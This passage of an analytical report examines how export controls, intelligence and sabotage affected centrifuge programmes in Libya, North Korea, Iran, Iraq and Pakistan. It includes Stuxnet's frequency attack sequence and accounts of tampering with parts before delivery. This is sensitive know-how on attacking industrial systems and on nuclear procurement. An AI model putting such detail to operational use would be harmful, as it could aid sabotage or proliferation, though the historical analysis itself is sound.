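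According to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*, the seizure prompted a raid in Johannesburg, where police found a system designed to operate 1,000 centrifuges and a videotape of Khan's laboratory in Pakistan. Seizing a part can therefore be more useful for finding other suppliers than for depriving the buyer of it.

Analysts were much less successful at judging what Libya could do with the parts. In 1999, American intelligence analysts estimated that Libya would not have a nuclear weapon before 2015. In 2001, after receiving new information about its purchases, they moved that date to 2007, which inspections showed was unrealistic. The WMD Commission blamed the error partly on analysts who treated buying equipment as proof that Libya could use it. Intelligence agencies had collected much more information about purchases than about anything else, and analysts may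 have given it too much weight as a result.

According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004), Libya had received a large number of P2 centrifuge components by December 2003, but no rotating parts for the 10,000 centrifuges it planned. The parts it had received were among the easiest to make, so they indicated how large a plant Libya wanted but very little about when it could run one. The IAEA also listed twelve locations linked to Libya's nuclear research, including a site for centrifuge experiments and a workshop for making parts. It learned about Libya's activities largely from Libyan declarations and visits after Libya had decided to cooperate.

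Even with good intelligence, the authorities missed some equipment. One container of P2 components stayed on the BBC China and reached Libya in March 2004, when Libya reported it. Tahir also claimed that aluminium castings from Turkey got through on the same ship, and that he sent electrical cabinets to Libya two weeks after the seizure. Arms Control Today reported that Libya and foreign governments had trouble accounting for all of Libya's nuclear equipment.

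Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up the programme. The WMD Commission considered the seizure a critical factor in Libya's decision to open its programmes, because it proved that Libya was secretly working on enrichment. But Libya had approached Britain about its weapons programmes that March, seven months before the seizure. The commission also suggests that slow progress may have contributed to the decision.

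Export licensing played little part in exposing Libya's centrifuge programme. The aluminium needed no licence, and the Malaysian factory's staff apparently suspected nothing. Export control lists may have helped indirectly, because a state that could not openly order a centrifuge plant had to rely on a few illicit suppliers. Khan's network offered everything from parts to training, so an intelligence agency that penetrated it could learn about several customers at once and could also tamper with parts before delivery.

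### North Korea's aluminium

In April 2003, German authorities stopped a shipment of aluminium tubes officially bound for China, though investigators believed it was meant for North Korea. SpaceWar, relaying a report in Der Spiegel, says the German firm Optronic had sold the 214 tubes, weighing 22 tonnes, to the North Korean company Nam Chon Gang, and that they were intercepted in Hamburg. Prairie Pundit's *North Korea's intentions demonstrated by their attempted purchases* (2003), a blog post quoting a press report, instead says French and German authorities seized the tubes from a ship in the eastern Mediterranean.

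The blog post adds that the seller had hoped to obtain as many as 2,000 tubes, which investigators thought would be enough for 3,500 centrifuges. *NKorea Obtains Aluminium Pipes From Russia For Uranium Program* (AFP, June 2005) relayed a Japanese newspaper report that North Korea had obtained 150 tons of aluminium piping from Russia and had tried to buy another 200 tons from Germany. The newspaper's sources, former senior American officials, said Washington had known about this months before it confronted North Korea over enrichment in October 2002.

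The figures are consistent. If 214 tubes weighed 22 tonnes, each weighed about 103 kg, so 2,000 of them would weigh about 206 tonnes, close to the reported 200. A centrifuge rotor has a thin wall and weighs far less, so the tubes were probably meant to be cut into casings, one or two per tube. At the investigators' ratio of tubes to centrifuges, the 150 tons from Russia would have been enough for about 2,600 machines, if the piping was similar.

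In November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall at its Yongbyon nuclear site that, their hosts said, contained 2,000 centrifuges. Estimates made in the years after North Korea ordered aluminium tubes had come fairly close. Nuclear Engineering International mentions a 2003 estimate of about 2,000 machines and a later Japanese one based on 2,700. The agreement may be partly luck, since the hosts said they had started building the hall only in 2009, and North Korea may have bought the aluminium for a different plant.

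Estimates of the machines' output were less accurate. Western officials thought the Japanese calculation implied 1 to 2 SWU a year per machine, while North Korea told its visitors that the hall produced 8,000 SWU a year, or 4 per machine. The visitors could not check this. Their hosts also said the rotors were made of an alloy containing iron, which would suggest steel. Analysts could not have learned this from an order for aluminium casings, because the same casing material can surround a weak rotor or a strong one.

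The aluminium purchases did not reveal the plant's location either. Foreign governments had watched Yongbyon by satellite for decades, but the hall became public only when North Korea chose to show it. In 2004 China questioned whether North Korea had an enrichment programme, although official analysts in Japan, South Korea and the United States were satisfied that it did. The North Korean government also disclosed another centrifuge hall itself, in September 2024, when state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un touring it but did not say where it was. Outside analysts have linked the photographs to Kangson, a site near Pyongyang that they had publicly suspected since 2018. State media showed Kim at a nuclear material production site again in January 2025.

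### Natanz and Fordow

Before anyone exposed its plant at Natanz, Iran's purchases included maraging steel, balancing machines and flow-forming machines, many of them from Germany and Switzerland, and it acquired about 2,000 centrifuge components. These orders were evidence of interest in centrifuges, but it was an opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, that revealed the site in August 2002. The source of the group's information is disputed, so an intelligence agency may already have known about the plant. IAEA inspectors visited in February 2003.

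Satellites could photograph the large construction site at Natanz. Purchase records would have been most useful if they had linked the buildings to centrifuges, but Iran could store or test parts in one place and install them in another. Nuclear Engineering International describes centrifuge work at a plasma physics laboratory in Tehran, and then at a company in a Tehran suburb, before Iran began installing machines at Natanz. Anyone who tracked an early delivery would therefore have found a laboratory rather than the Natanz site.

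Iran built its second plant, Fordow, into a mountain near Qom. It told the IAEA about the plant in September 2009, days before the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that their intelligence agencies had been watching the site. The three governments did not publish what first led them to it. A component purchase may have contributed, but nothing on the public record shows that one did.

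By then purchases had become harder to interpret because Iran had an openly declared plant at Natanz. It planned to install about 50,000 centrifuges there and about 3,000 at the hidden plant, Fordow. If Iran had bought the same parts for both, Fordow would have added only 6 percent to the Natanz order, which analysts could easily have attributed to spares or breakages. Iran had also begun making many parts itself, which left fewer foreign orders to trace.

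### Iraq's rocket tubes

In March 2001 American intelligence reported that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. Foreign authorities seized a shipment, and American specialists examined samples. The CIA concluded that the tubes were most likely for centrifuge rotors. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main centrifuge specialists, thought they were more likely for rockets. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq traces the resulting argument up to the American-led invasion of 2003.

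The tubes were 81 mm across, within the trigger list's range for rotors, and their alloy, 7075-T6, is normally strong enough to meet the list's threshold. But in 1996 Iraq had declared to inspectors a rocket that used tubes of the same alloy, diameter and wall thickness. This exact match was much better evidence of how Iraq intended to use the tubes than the match with the list, which showed only that they could be useful in a centrifuge.

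The quantity also suggested that the tubes were for rockets. According to the WMD Commission, Iraq wanted enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, which could have produced 170 to 260 kg of highly enriched uranium a year. If that uranium were weapon grade, each machine would have done only about a third of a SWU a year, compared with the 1 to 2 SWU that Western officials thought plausible for the early G-1 type. No state with a secret weapons programme had ever run so many machines. The Department of Energy thought it highly unlikely that Iraq would choose such an inefficient design, especially as Iraq had already built, before 1991, a prototype with carbon-fibre rotors that could do four to five times as much work.

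Other arguments for the centrifuge explanation were no stronger. Analysts thought that Iraq was paying too much for rocket tubes, at up to $17.50 each, but an American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for similar tubes made to looser tolerances. The CIA regarded the tight tolerances Iraq requested as a sign of centrifuge use. The Department of Energy replied that inexperienced engineers often ask for needless precision when they copy a design, and that the tubes would have needed substantial changes to serve as rotors. A CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but in September 2002 the agency rejected the idea because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

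The following month, most American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. They cited the tubes, along with Iraq's attempts to buy magnets, high-speed balancing machines and machine tools. The Department of Energy disagreed that the tubes were for centrifuges but accepted the overall conclusion, partly because of the other attempted purchases. Intelligence sources had already indicated that the magnets were probably for missiles. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had not tried to revive its nuclear weapons programme after 1991, and that the tubes were most likely for rockets.

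The error is understandable, because in 1991 inspectors had discovered a much larger Iraqi programme than any intelligence agency had expected, and analysts were determined not to be fooled again. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA dismissed this as a cover story. No purchase record could have changed analysts' minds once they treated an innocent explanation as evidence of guilt.

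### Why rare buyers produce false alarms

Careful officials can also raise many false alarms, because innocent buyers far outnumber secret enrichment programmes. Suppose a licensing office reviews 10,000 orders a year, 5 of them for secret centrifuge programmes, and flags 60 percent of the illicit orders and 1 percent of the innocent ones. It will flag 3 illicit orders and about 100 innocent ones, so only about 3 percent of its alarms will be real. Even if it caught all 5, fewer than 5 percent of its alarms would be real.

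The same calculation can be written in terms of odds:

odds after an alarm = odds before × (share of illicit orders flagged ÷ share of innocent orders flagged)

Before screening, the odds that an order is illicit are 5 to 9,995, or about 1 to 2,000. An illicit order is 60 times as likely as a legitimate one to be flagged, so a flag raises the odds to about 3 to 100. A flag is strong evidence, but most flagged orders are still legitimate because illicit ones are so rare.

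Screening works much better when officials already have a reason to suspect the buyer. Suppose the office applies the same test to 1,000 orders from companies linked to a known smuggling network, 50 of them illicit. It will flag 30 illicit orders and about 10 innocent ones, so three out of four flagged orders will be illicit. This helps explain why the Libyan case went so well. Malaysian nuclear experts who saw photographs of the parts from the BBC China could not say with confidence that they belonged to a centrifuge, and the Inspector General of Police said they would have needed to know about the secret network first.

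Iraq's history likewise justified more initial suspicion than an unknown buyer would deserve. The mistake was giving too little weight to evidence that made centrifuge use less likely, such as the exact match with a rocket that Iraq had already declared.

### Quantities and combinations

A second test can remove many false alarms. In the first example, suppose officials also check whether each flagged buyer has ordered other centrifuge parts in matching quantities. If 80 percent of the illicit buyers and 5 percent of the innocent ones have, about 2.4 illicit orders and 5 innocent ones remain flagged. About a third of the alarms are then real, up from 3 percent.

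This works only if few innocent buyers order the same combination. A rocket factory may have good reasons to buy aluminium tubes, magnets and machine tools. If the second test flags half the innocent buyers instead of 5 percent, about 50 false alarms remain alongside the 2.4 real ones, so still less than 5 percent of the alarms are real. The American agencies made this kind of mistake when they counted Iraq's other purchases as support for their view that the tubes were for centrifuges.

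The BBC China's cargo was a more informative combination of parts. Many industries use metal casings or vacuum equipment, but far fewer need 2,208 casings, 2,208 molecular pumps and 2,208 crash rings. The Malaysian experts had similarly said of their photographs that they could not identify the device without seeing a significant portion of the assembly. Quantities can indicate end use, as noted in the trigger list, and ordinary parts become suspicious when somebody orders the same number of each. Quantity can also be evidence against a centrifuge explanation, and should have been treated that way in Iraq.

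Albright and colleagues recommend watch lists of key goods because these can reveal a suspicious combination of orders, and they want governments and companies to share more information about suspicious enquiries. But a combination can be spotted only if someone brings the orders together. The aluminium for Libya's plant came from a supplier in Singapore, the machined parts from Malaysia and the electrical cabinets from Turkey, so no single government would have seen the whole combination in its own export records. Even an investigator with SCOPE's complete sales records would not have traced the parts to Libya, because police found documents only for deliveries to Dubai.

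## Frequency converters as a controlled part and a sabotage target

A centrifuge plant needs only a few frequency converters, the power supplies that set the speed of its rotors, whereas Libya ordered casings and pumps by the thousand. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, expect at least two converters for each cascade of 164 machines at Iran's main plant. At two per cascade, each converter drives about 80 rotors, and the small hidden plant of some 1,600 P1 centrifuges would need about 20 converters. Stopping a single shipment could therefore idle hundreds of machines. In 1978 Britain tried to stop Pakistan from buying converters, and about thirty years later a computer worm used converters to attack centrifuges.

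### Pakistan's orders from Emerson

The seller was the Swindon subsidiary of the American company Emerson Electric. British officials, who called the converters inverters, knew of Pakistan's interest three years before they restricted sales. *Pages 185-186 from FCO 96/1077* (2023), an online archive's summary of a Foreign Office file, mentions a September 1975 minute on what British Nuclear Fuels had done about this interest. Dutch officials noted Pakistan's approach to Emerson around the time of a Urenco security meeting that October. Neither they nor the Germans proposed further action, and one point considered was that the model was unclassified.

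In 1976 Britain learned that Pakistan wanted inverters for an ordnance factory in Rawalpindi. Officials had reason to suspect that the inverters were for centrifuges but saw no legal way to stop the export, so they did nothing. By March 1978 Emerson had received a second enquiry, and slight changes in the specification made British experts more confident that the equipment was for a centrifuge plant. Britain asked the United States whether the Nuclear Suppliers Group's trigger list covered inverters. Locke (1978) replied in a State Department memorandum, *UK Inquiry on Exports of Inverters to Pakistan*, that they might fall within the spirit of the list if not its letter. Locke also told the British that the United States had no information about any Pakistani work on centrifuges.

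India's foreign minister told the Rajya Sabha (1978), the upper house of India's parliament, that a German company, TEAM, had bought a consignment from Emerson for supply to Pakistan. Frank Allaun, a Labour MP, asked about the purchase in the House of Commons that July. Tony Benn, the energy secretary, replied that equipment specially designed for centrifuges had not been under export control at the time but now was (Hansard, *HC Deb 21 July 1978 vol 954 cc454-5W*).

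Benn's rule might not have covered Emerson's next contract, for 12 large inverters worth £1.25 million, or about £104,000 each. Emerson refused to abandon the deal, according to a news item summarised in *Page 130 from FCO 372113* (2023). *Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113* (2023) states that the patented features of Emerson's design were not specific to centrifuges. So the company could have argued that it had not specially designed the inverters for centrifuges, much as VDT later argued about its steel tubes.

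From 9 November 1978 the British government required an export licence for any inverter with a multi-phase output of 600 to 2,000 Hz, regardless of its destination or the purpose it was made for, as Cecil Parkinson, a trade minister, explained in Hansard's *HC Deb 11 July 1979 vol 970 c200W* (1979). Ministers had decided to refuse a licence for Pakistan's order, according to *Pages 59-62 from FCO 372113* (2023). Britain controlled general-purpose inverters well before the Nuclear Suppliers Group created its dual-use list.

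The ban still came late for Pakistan's plant, though how late is uncertain. A shipment left Tilbury docks for Pakistan in August 1978. The government called it a common industrial power supply, unrelated to the disputed contract, in a letter summarised in *Page 9 from FCO 372113* (2023). Allaun said in July 1979 that the shipment had proved relevant to Pakistan's weapons programme. He also claimed that a third of the total order had gone before the ban, and that the rest was finished and still in the factory. Parkinson did not confirm either claim. *Nuclear Proliferation Today* (Spector, 1984) puts Pakistan's purchases from Emerson at more than sixty inverters. That figure may include earlier orders, since the 12 belonged to one contract. At two per cascade, sixty could run nearly 5,000 centrifuges, although Emerson's units may have been a different size from Iran's.

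### Pakistan buys the components instead

*Pages 75-80 from FCO 372113* (2023) records the Foreign Office's view that refusing to export inverters might at best delay Pakistan's programme, because Pakistan already had the technology to produce them. Its engineers had similar units from a previous contract, training in how to repair them and comprehensive design information, so an ordinary electronics firm could probably have copied them. Another note, *Page 86 from FCO 372113* (2023), argued that learning to make inverters would take Pakistan significantly longer than buying them. These assessments can both be right, and both imply that the control would delay the programme.

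Britain's controls on inverters could work only if other suppliers also refused to sell them. Britain told other governments that the lack of a control-list entry for inverters was a "potentially serious loophole" and asked them to introduce similar controls, according to the National Security Archive (2011). It also gave Washington a list of countries that made inverters or might be able to. The two governments did not approach every country on it. Washington did not contact Israel, South Korea or Taiwan, in case they refused to cooperate or told Pakistan. It postponed an approach to China because it did not believe that China would help Pakistan acquire nuclear weapons, a judgement that looks poor after China's sale of ring magnets to Pakistan. West Germany took additional steps to control inverters after American approaches in 1979.

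Pakistan then began buying parts for inverters. In July 1980 two officials of its atomic energy commission arrived secretly in Montreal with a list of components, according to *Report Pak N-chief smuggled devices from Canada* in the Indian newspaper DNA, which describes a study based on Canadian court papers. Two small electrical shops bought the parts from manufacturers, and the officials' contacts repackaged and shipped them through the Middle East. Spector reports that the three men Canada charged in December had made at least five earlier shipments of similar American electronics. Two of them paid fines of $3,000 each on a minor charge. The court acquitted the third because hearsay rules prevented prosecutors from explaining what the two officials did for Pakistan.

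Spector writes that Turkish companies also bought millions of dollars' worth of similar components and sent them to Pakistan for more than a year before the trade became public in June 1981. Britain had extended its own controls to parts and sub-assemblies in 1979, but those controls did not affect what a shop in Montreal could buy.

American officials had partly wanted this result. *Report on Diplomatic Actions Taken Concerning Foreign, Nuclear-Related Supplies to Pakistan* (Williamson, 1981) lists forcing Pakistan to make items itself as one aim of the diplomatic campaign, because the work would tie up its few skilled engineers and managers. A Pakistani team assembling inverters from Canadian parts was a success by that reasoning, but it was also harder to monitor, because an order for electronic components is much weaker evidence of a centrifuge program than an order for finished inverters.

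### Ordinary drives and listed drives

Fast converters have many uses besides textile machinery and machine tools. *Stuxnet Worm Targets Automated Systems for Frequency Converters* (Albright and Stricker, 2010) mentions turbomolecular pumps, which produce high vacuums and are common in high-technology industries.

The 600 Hz threshold does separate useful converters from poor ones for the IR-1, the centrifuge Iran copied from Pakistan's P1. The IR-1's rotor has a nominal frequency of about 1,064 Hz and a wall speed of 334 metres per second, which implies a diameter of about 100 mm. At 600 Hz, its wall speed would be only 188 metres per second. If output follows the square of speed, it would fall to about a third.

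The highest frequency of a modern drive may be a software setting. A manufacturer can sell the same hardware in one version that stays below the control threshold and another that exceeds it, and a customs officer may see no difference between them. Measuring a drive's output doesn't show what the hardware could do with other software. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list therefore requires governments to take hardware and software limits into account, and it separately lists software and codes made to unlock the performance of a restricted converter. Applying the control thus depends partly on judging how secure a manufacturer's software lock is.

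### Iran's converters and the Turkish power supplies

Iran bought converters from German, Turkish and other foreign companies, and changed suppliers several times. A Tehran firm, Fararo Paya, also sold them under its own name. Albright and Stricker did not know whether the firm supplied the enrichment programme. If it did, they thought it unlikely that it made the converters from scratch, and expected that it either bought complete units abroad or assembled them from major foreign subcomponents, which were less tightly controlled. Assembling them from subcomponents would resemble what Pakistan had done in Montreal.

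An Iranian company was advertising a frequency converter on its website by 2013, according to Albright and colleagues' survey of illicit nuclear trade. The advertisement is weak evidence of domestic production, because a company can put its label on an imported unit or build one around imported electronics.

In the mid-2000s Iran declared much of its centrifuge equipment to the IAEA, but not the source or type of the frequency converters at its main Natanz plant. Officials close to the agency told Albright, Brannan and Walrond that inspectors did not know what the converters were. An intelligence service that knew their make would have known more about the plant's equipment than the inspectors did.

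Albright, Brannan and Walrond cite a New York Times report that a foreign intelligence operation had sabotaged power units that Iran bought in Turkey. They took these units to be frequency converters and describe the damage at the Natanz pilot plant as limited. A more specific claim, that the units destroyed about 50 centrifuges in 2006, is often repeated, but their account includes neither a date nor a number. Fifty machines would be less than a third of one cascade at the main plant. Saboteurs reportedly tampered with other centrifuge parts too, but a faulty power supply is unusual because it can damage many rotors without anyone touching them.

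### How Stuxnet used the converters

Stuxnet, which researchers first analysed publicly in 2010, gave harmful instructions to converters that were already installed, so its makers did not need to supply faulty ones. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011) concluded in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, an analysis for the security company Symantec, that the worm was meant to reprogram industrial controllers and hide the changes from the operators. The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection, so the worm would have had to arrive on a removable drive, perhaps one that a staff member carried in from an infected computer.

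The worm attacked only where it found a particular Siemens controller and communications module, along with at least 33 converters made by either Fararo Paya or the Finnish company Vacon. A module at Natanz had 18 cascades and so probably at least 36 converters, which suggests that the attackers were targeting a whole module. Symantec's *Stuxnet breakthrough* adds that the converters had to be running between 807 and 1,210 Hz, a range few industrial applications use.

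Researchers worked out the attack sequence for plants with mainly Finnish converters. The worm commanded the converters to raise their frequency towards 1,410 Hz for 15 minutes, then let normal operation resume. About 27 days later it commanded them to drop towards 2 Hz for 50 minutes and then return to 1,064 Hz. The sequence repeated after another 27 days. During each attack the worm switched off the warnings and safety controls that would have alerted operators.

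An IR-1 rotor turning at 1,410 Hz has a wall speed of 443 metres per second, and its aluminium tubes fail at about 440 to 450. The stress on its wall is 76 percent higher than at the nominal speed. But the converters accelerated slowly, and Albright, Brannan and Walrond calculated that after 15 minutes the frequency would have reached only 1,324 to 1,381 Hz, depending on where it started. That may still have been enough to break rotors, because it could have taken them through a bending resonance. During the 50-minute slowdown, the frequency might have fallen by less than 200 Hz, so the rotors would not necessarily have come near a standstill. The worm did not block the system that empties uranium gas from centrifuges in an emergency, so safety equipment may have saved some of them.

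The attackers targeted valves before converters. An earlier version of Stuxnet, apparently active by late 2007, closed valves in six of the 18 cascades in a module, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). Ralph Langner (2013), a German specialist in industrial control systems, concluded that the attackers moved from complex, stealthy methods to simpler ones and accepted a greater risk of discovery.

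The frequencies are good evidence that the worm was designed to attack the IR-1. They matched both the centrifuge's nominal speed, which an official had given researchers privately in 2008, and the speed at which it breaks. It is less certain that the worm damaged Natanz, because Albright, Brannan and Walrond could not confirm that the plant used either make of converter.

### Where the estimate of 1,000 machines comes from

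IAEA inspectors recorded how many cascades were enriching uranium, how many were under vacuum without being fed, and how many had machines disconnected, but they did not count broken centrifuges. Most of the problems were in A26, the second module at Natanz. The figures come from Albright, Brannan and Walrond's table, and the last column adds up the cascades in all three modules.

| Date of count | A26 cascades enriching | A26 under vacuum, not fed | A26 with machines disconnected | Cascades enriching in the whole plant |
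|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 28 |
| 2 November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 24 |
| 31 January 2010 | 6 | 1 | 11 | 23 |
| 24 May 2010 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 24 |

Eleven cascades contain 1,804 machines, but Iran may have disconnected cascades in which some machines still worked. Albright, Brannan and Walrond estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 machines. They did not set out each step, but they may have counted the six cascades, containing 984 machines, that the table shows going from disconnected to under vacuum between January and May.

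That is far more than ordinary wear would explain. Officials close to the IAEA said that 10 percent of IR-1s could fail each year. About 5,900 machines were enriching or under vacuum in November 2009, so at that rate about 150 would have failed in three months.

The machines in module A26 may instead have broken because their parts were badly made or assembled, especially if it was the first module that Iran built from its own components, but this does not explain why they took so long to fail. The timing fits a cyberattack better. In November 2010 Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that a virus had reached the country's nuclear sites "one year and several months ago", but claimed that Iran had caught it before it did any harm. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that month to problems with "a limited number" of centrifuges. Both men had reason to play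 down the damage, which makes Ahmadinejad's admission more credible.

Symantec later described a second attack routine in the worm that expected six groups of 164 devices, again 984 in total. This supports Natanz as the target, but it cannot confirm how many machines broke, because Symantec's *Updated W32.Stuxnet Dossier Available* says the routine was incomplete and disabled.

### How much enrichment Iran lost

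At the end of 2010, Langner expected that Stuxnet had already damaged many more than 984 centrifuges, because it was designed to work slowly. Yet Natanz produced low-enriched uranium significantly faster between November 2009 and February 2010, while the centrifuges in A26 were being removed, and kept up the higher rate for months afterwards.

Part of the explanation is in the table. Twelve A26 cascades were under vacuum and producing nothing in November, and they probably contained most of the disconnected machines. The number of cascades enriching across the whole plant fell only from 24 to 23. The larger drop in the table, from 28 to 24, came between August and November, before anyone disconnected a machine.

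Any estimate of the loss therefore depends on how many of A26's cascades would have been running without Stuxnet. If the number had stayed at its August level of 10, Iran lost the use of four cascades, or 656 machines. If all 18 would have been running, it lost 12, or 1,968 machines. Using the P1 output given by Wood and colleagues, these losses would be equivalent to roughly 10 and 31 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year. Both figures are probably too high, because Iran's centrifuges were performing far below their design level. If A26 was failing for reasons unrelated to Stuxnet, Iran lost less to the attack, or even nothing.

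Iran also used more uranium for the same output in the months after February 2010, possibly because its centrifuges were separating isotopes less efficiently. In November it halted enrichment at the plant for a time without explanation. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, asked whether Stuxnet was the cause and noted that output might have fallen. By February 2011 the Institute for Science and International Security had concluded in a draft report that Stuxnet delayed the centrifuge programme at Natanz in 2010 and helped to slow its expansion, but did not delay the build-up of enriched uranium. Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011) quotes that conclusion from a press report, which also described the arrival of hundreds of replacement machines. Slower expansion with steady output best fits the inspectors'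 counts.

### Denying, watching and corrupting the same part

When only a few firms supply a part, a government can block its sale, learn from the orders the firms receive, or arrange for the buyer to get a faulty one. Britain's experience with Emerson shows how blocking sales conflicts with learning from orders. The orders of 1976 and 1978 revealed Pakistan's interest in centrifuges while such purchases were still legal. After Britain published a frequency range and refused the sale, Pakistan knew which purchases would attract attention, and it turned to components and small shops.

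The lead was not completely lost, because in 1980 Emerson told the Department of Energy about another possible order for Pakistan, according to *Pages 8-9 from FCO 961107 Nuclear Power Matters in Pakistan 1980* (2023). A published control had given the company a reason to ask before filling the order. Emerson was willing to fill it, having lost money on the earlier contract, but knew the sale might look bad if it became public.

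Refusing exports can also hinder sabotage. A saboteur who tampers with a part needs the buyer to receive it. Stuxnet instead needed a plant with enough converters of the right makes and the right Siemens controllers. Siemens had stopped selling those controllers to Iran after the IAEA found that Iran had probably diverted earlier ones to its nuclear programme. If this had forced Iran to use another make, the worm would have done nothing. Iran often changed converter suppliers, which may have protected part of the plant in the same way. Albright, Brannan and Walrond suggest that the first module, A24, may have escaped obvious damage because it had too few of the targeted converters to trigger an attack.

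Sabotage in turn gives the buyer a reason to distrust imports. Ahmadinejad blamed software that enemies had "installed in electronic parts", and a buyer who believes this will inspect foreign equipment more carefully or try to make their own. Home production leaves fewer shipments to tamper with, but it would not have protected Iran from Stuxnet, which had a separate attack sequence for Fararo Paya's converters. The attackers needed to know which converter the plant used and how to reach its controller, and they could learn both without selling Iran anything.

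## Covert tampering with centrifuge parts before delivery

Stuxnet damaged equipment that Iran had already installed. An intelligence service can also let a purchase go ahead and alter the parts before they reach the buyer. The fault has to escape inspection but cause trouble in use. The buyer loses machines if the tampering works. Even if it finds the fault, it no longer knows which suppliers to trust.

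American agencies were tampering with technology before delivery in the early 1980s. Eli Lake's *Operation Sabotage*, a 2010 magazine article, describes how a Soviet colonel working for French intelligence exposed Line X, a branch of the KGB that obtained Western technology through dummy companies and smugglers. The CIA then fed Line X altered computer chips, turbines and plans. Gus Weiss, a National Security Council official who helped devise the scheme, thought it would succeed even if a double agent revealed it, because the Soviets would then doubt everything Line X had collected.

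A few altered parts can do a lot of harm. Suppose an intelligence service alters 1 percent of the parts of one type, and each of the 164 machines in a cascade uses one part of that type. A cascade then has a 1 − 0.99¹⁶⁴, or about 81 percent, chance of containing at least one altered part. A buyer who tests 50 parts at random still has about a 60 percent chance of finding nothing wrong, and can be certain only by testing every part.

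The evidence that anyone has done this to centrifuge programmes varies greatly in quality. The table runs from the best-documented case to the worst.

| Case | Best public source | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| The Tinner family's paid work for the CIA | Swiss court and parliamentary records | When it began, and whether it involved altered parts |
| Weaker aluminium tubes sent to an Iranian buyer | American court records | Whether the tubes were for centrifuges |
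| Altered vacuum pumps in Iran and Libya | Inspectors' findings, as journalists reported them | Whether the pumps damaged any centrifuges |
| A chemical meant to clog centrifuges | A former Israeli officer using an alias | Whether Iran ever received it |
| Faults or explosives in Iranian imports | Iranian officials | Who altered the goods, and whether anyone did |

### The Tinners and the CIA

Urs Tinner, the consultant who collected the drawings at the Malaysian factory, worked for the CIA, as did his father Friedrich and his brother Marco. The Tinners were a family of Swiss engineers. Friedrich, a specialist in vacuum technology, had worked with Khan since the 1970s, and Marco looked after the family company's accounts.

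*Affaire Tinner* (2009), by the Délégation des Commissions de gestion, the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, cites a minister's letter about a "search" of the Tinners' home on 21 June 2003. Six American agents copied all the electronic data they found and persuaded Marco to cooperate. But Albright and Rietz, in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*, report that the family's $1 million contract with a CIA front company was dated 18 June. At least one of the Tinners had therefore probably agreed to help before the agents arrived.

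According to press reports, the CIA recruited Urs in 2000 or 2001. Friedrich's testimony at the family's 2012 trial implied that the work began only in 2003, and Urs did not contradict him. Claiming longer service might have helped their defence, which makes Friedrich's version more believable, although the CIA would also have preferred the shorter story.

The court was unimpressed by the family's work for the CIA. The Tinners refused to explain what they had contributed, and the judges concluded that fear and money had motivated them more than any wish to bring down Khan's network. The judges traced 25.6 million Swiss francs in payments to the family, of which 22.5 million came from Khan's associate Tahir.

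The claim that the Tinners helped to sabotage equipment comes from a New York Times report of August 2008, which AFP's *CIA used Swiss to thwart foreign nuclear programs* summarises. Albright and Rietz's account of the trial doesn't mention altered parts. It does mention that the CIA paid for goods the Tinners had made for Khan's network but could no longer sell, including specialised valves. The family had an order for 1,500 valves worth up to 3 million francs. Buying them would have kept them from Libya without any tampering.

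### The vacuum pumps

Centrifuge rotors spin in a vacuum, so one failed pump can damage many machines. According to AFP's summary, IAEA inspectors in 2003 and 2004 found vacuum pumps in Iran and Libya that looked perfect but did not work properly because somebody had sabotaged them.

The German magazine Focus reported in 2005 that seven pumps made by the German company Pfeiffer had gone to American national laboratories in 2000 and ended up in Iran and Libya. The Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS) repeats this in *Eli Lake's New Report and the Inadvertent Conflation of Sources* and adds that one pump reached Natanz through a trading company in Dubai, according to a senior official close to the IAEA. David Albright, the institute's president, told Eli Lake that the Oak Ridge and Los Alamos laboratories had modified the pumps, either to bug them or to make them break down.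 A senior intelligence official confirmed this to Lake.

This is better evidence than a single anonymous claim, because inspectors had the pumps and the sales led back to American laboratories. But the public knows the inspectors' findings only through journalists and unnamed officials. Albright said that breaking the vacuum could destroy hundreds of centrifuges, or thousands with luck. If the pump at Natanz had wrecked a whole cascade, Iran would have lost 164 machines, but none of these accounts reports such a loss.

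Lake's article originally cited Albright for the claim that the Tinners had sold the pumps. The magazine printed a correction because Albright did not know whether they were involved. The dates also make it doubtful that the Tinners had any role in the sale as CIA agents. If Friedrich's testimony was accurate, the family started working for the agency the same year inspectors began finding the pumps.

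### The aluminium tubes

In September 2007 an Iranian businessman ordered 1,800 feet of high-strength aluminium tubing from a company in Illinois, supposedly for oil firms in the United Arab Emirates. The tubing was made of the same 7075 alloy as Iraq's rocket tubes and needed a licence. *United States of America v. Nicholas Kaiga* (Green, 2013), a federal agent's sworn statement, describes how an American export officer visited the buyer's address and found a different company there. The Department of Commerce refused the licence in February 2008, by which time the seller was cooperating with investigators.

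The buyer then tried to route the tubes to Malaysia through a Belgian firm run by Nicholas Kaiga. The material needed an export licence for Malaysia but not for Belgium. King's College London's *Nicholas Kaiga and transhipment of aluminium tubes* (2014) reports that American authorities replaced it with a weaker alloy, 6061, which needed no export licence. The seller shipped the substitute in November 2011. The buyer noticed the substitution and emailed photographs from an internet address in Iran. Kaiga later admitted knowingly evading the controls, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Newly Unsealed Federal Indictment Charges Iranian Businessman*.

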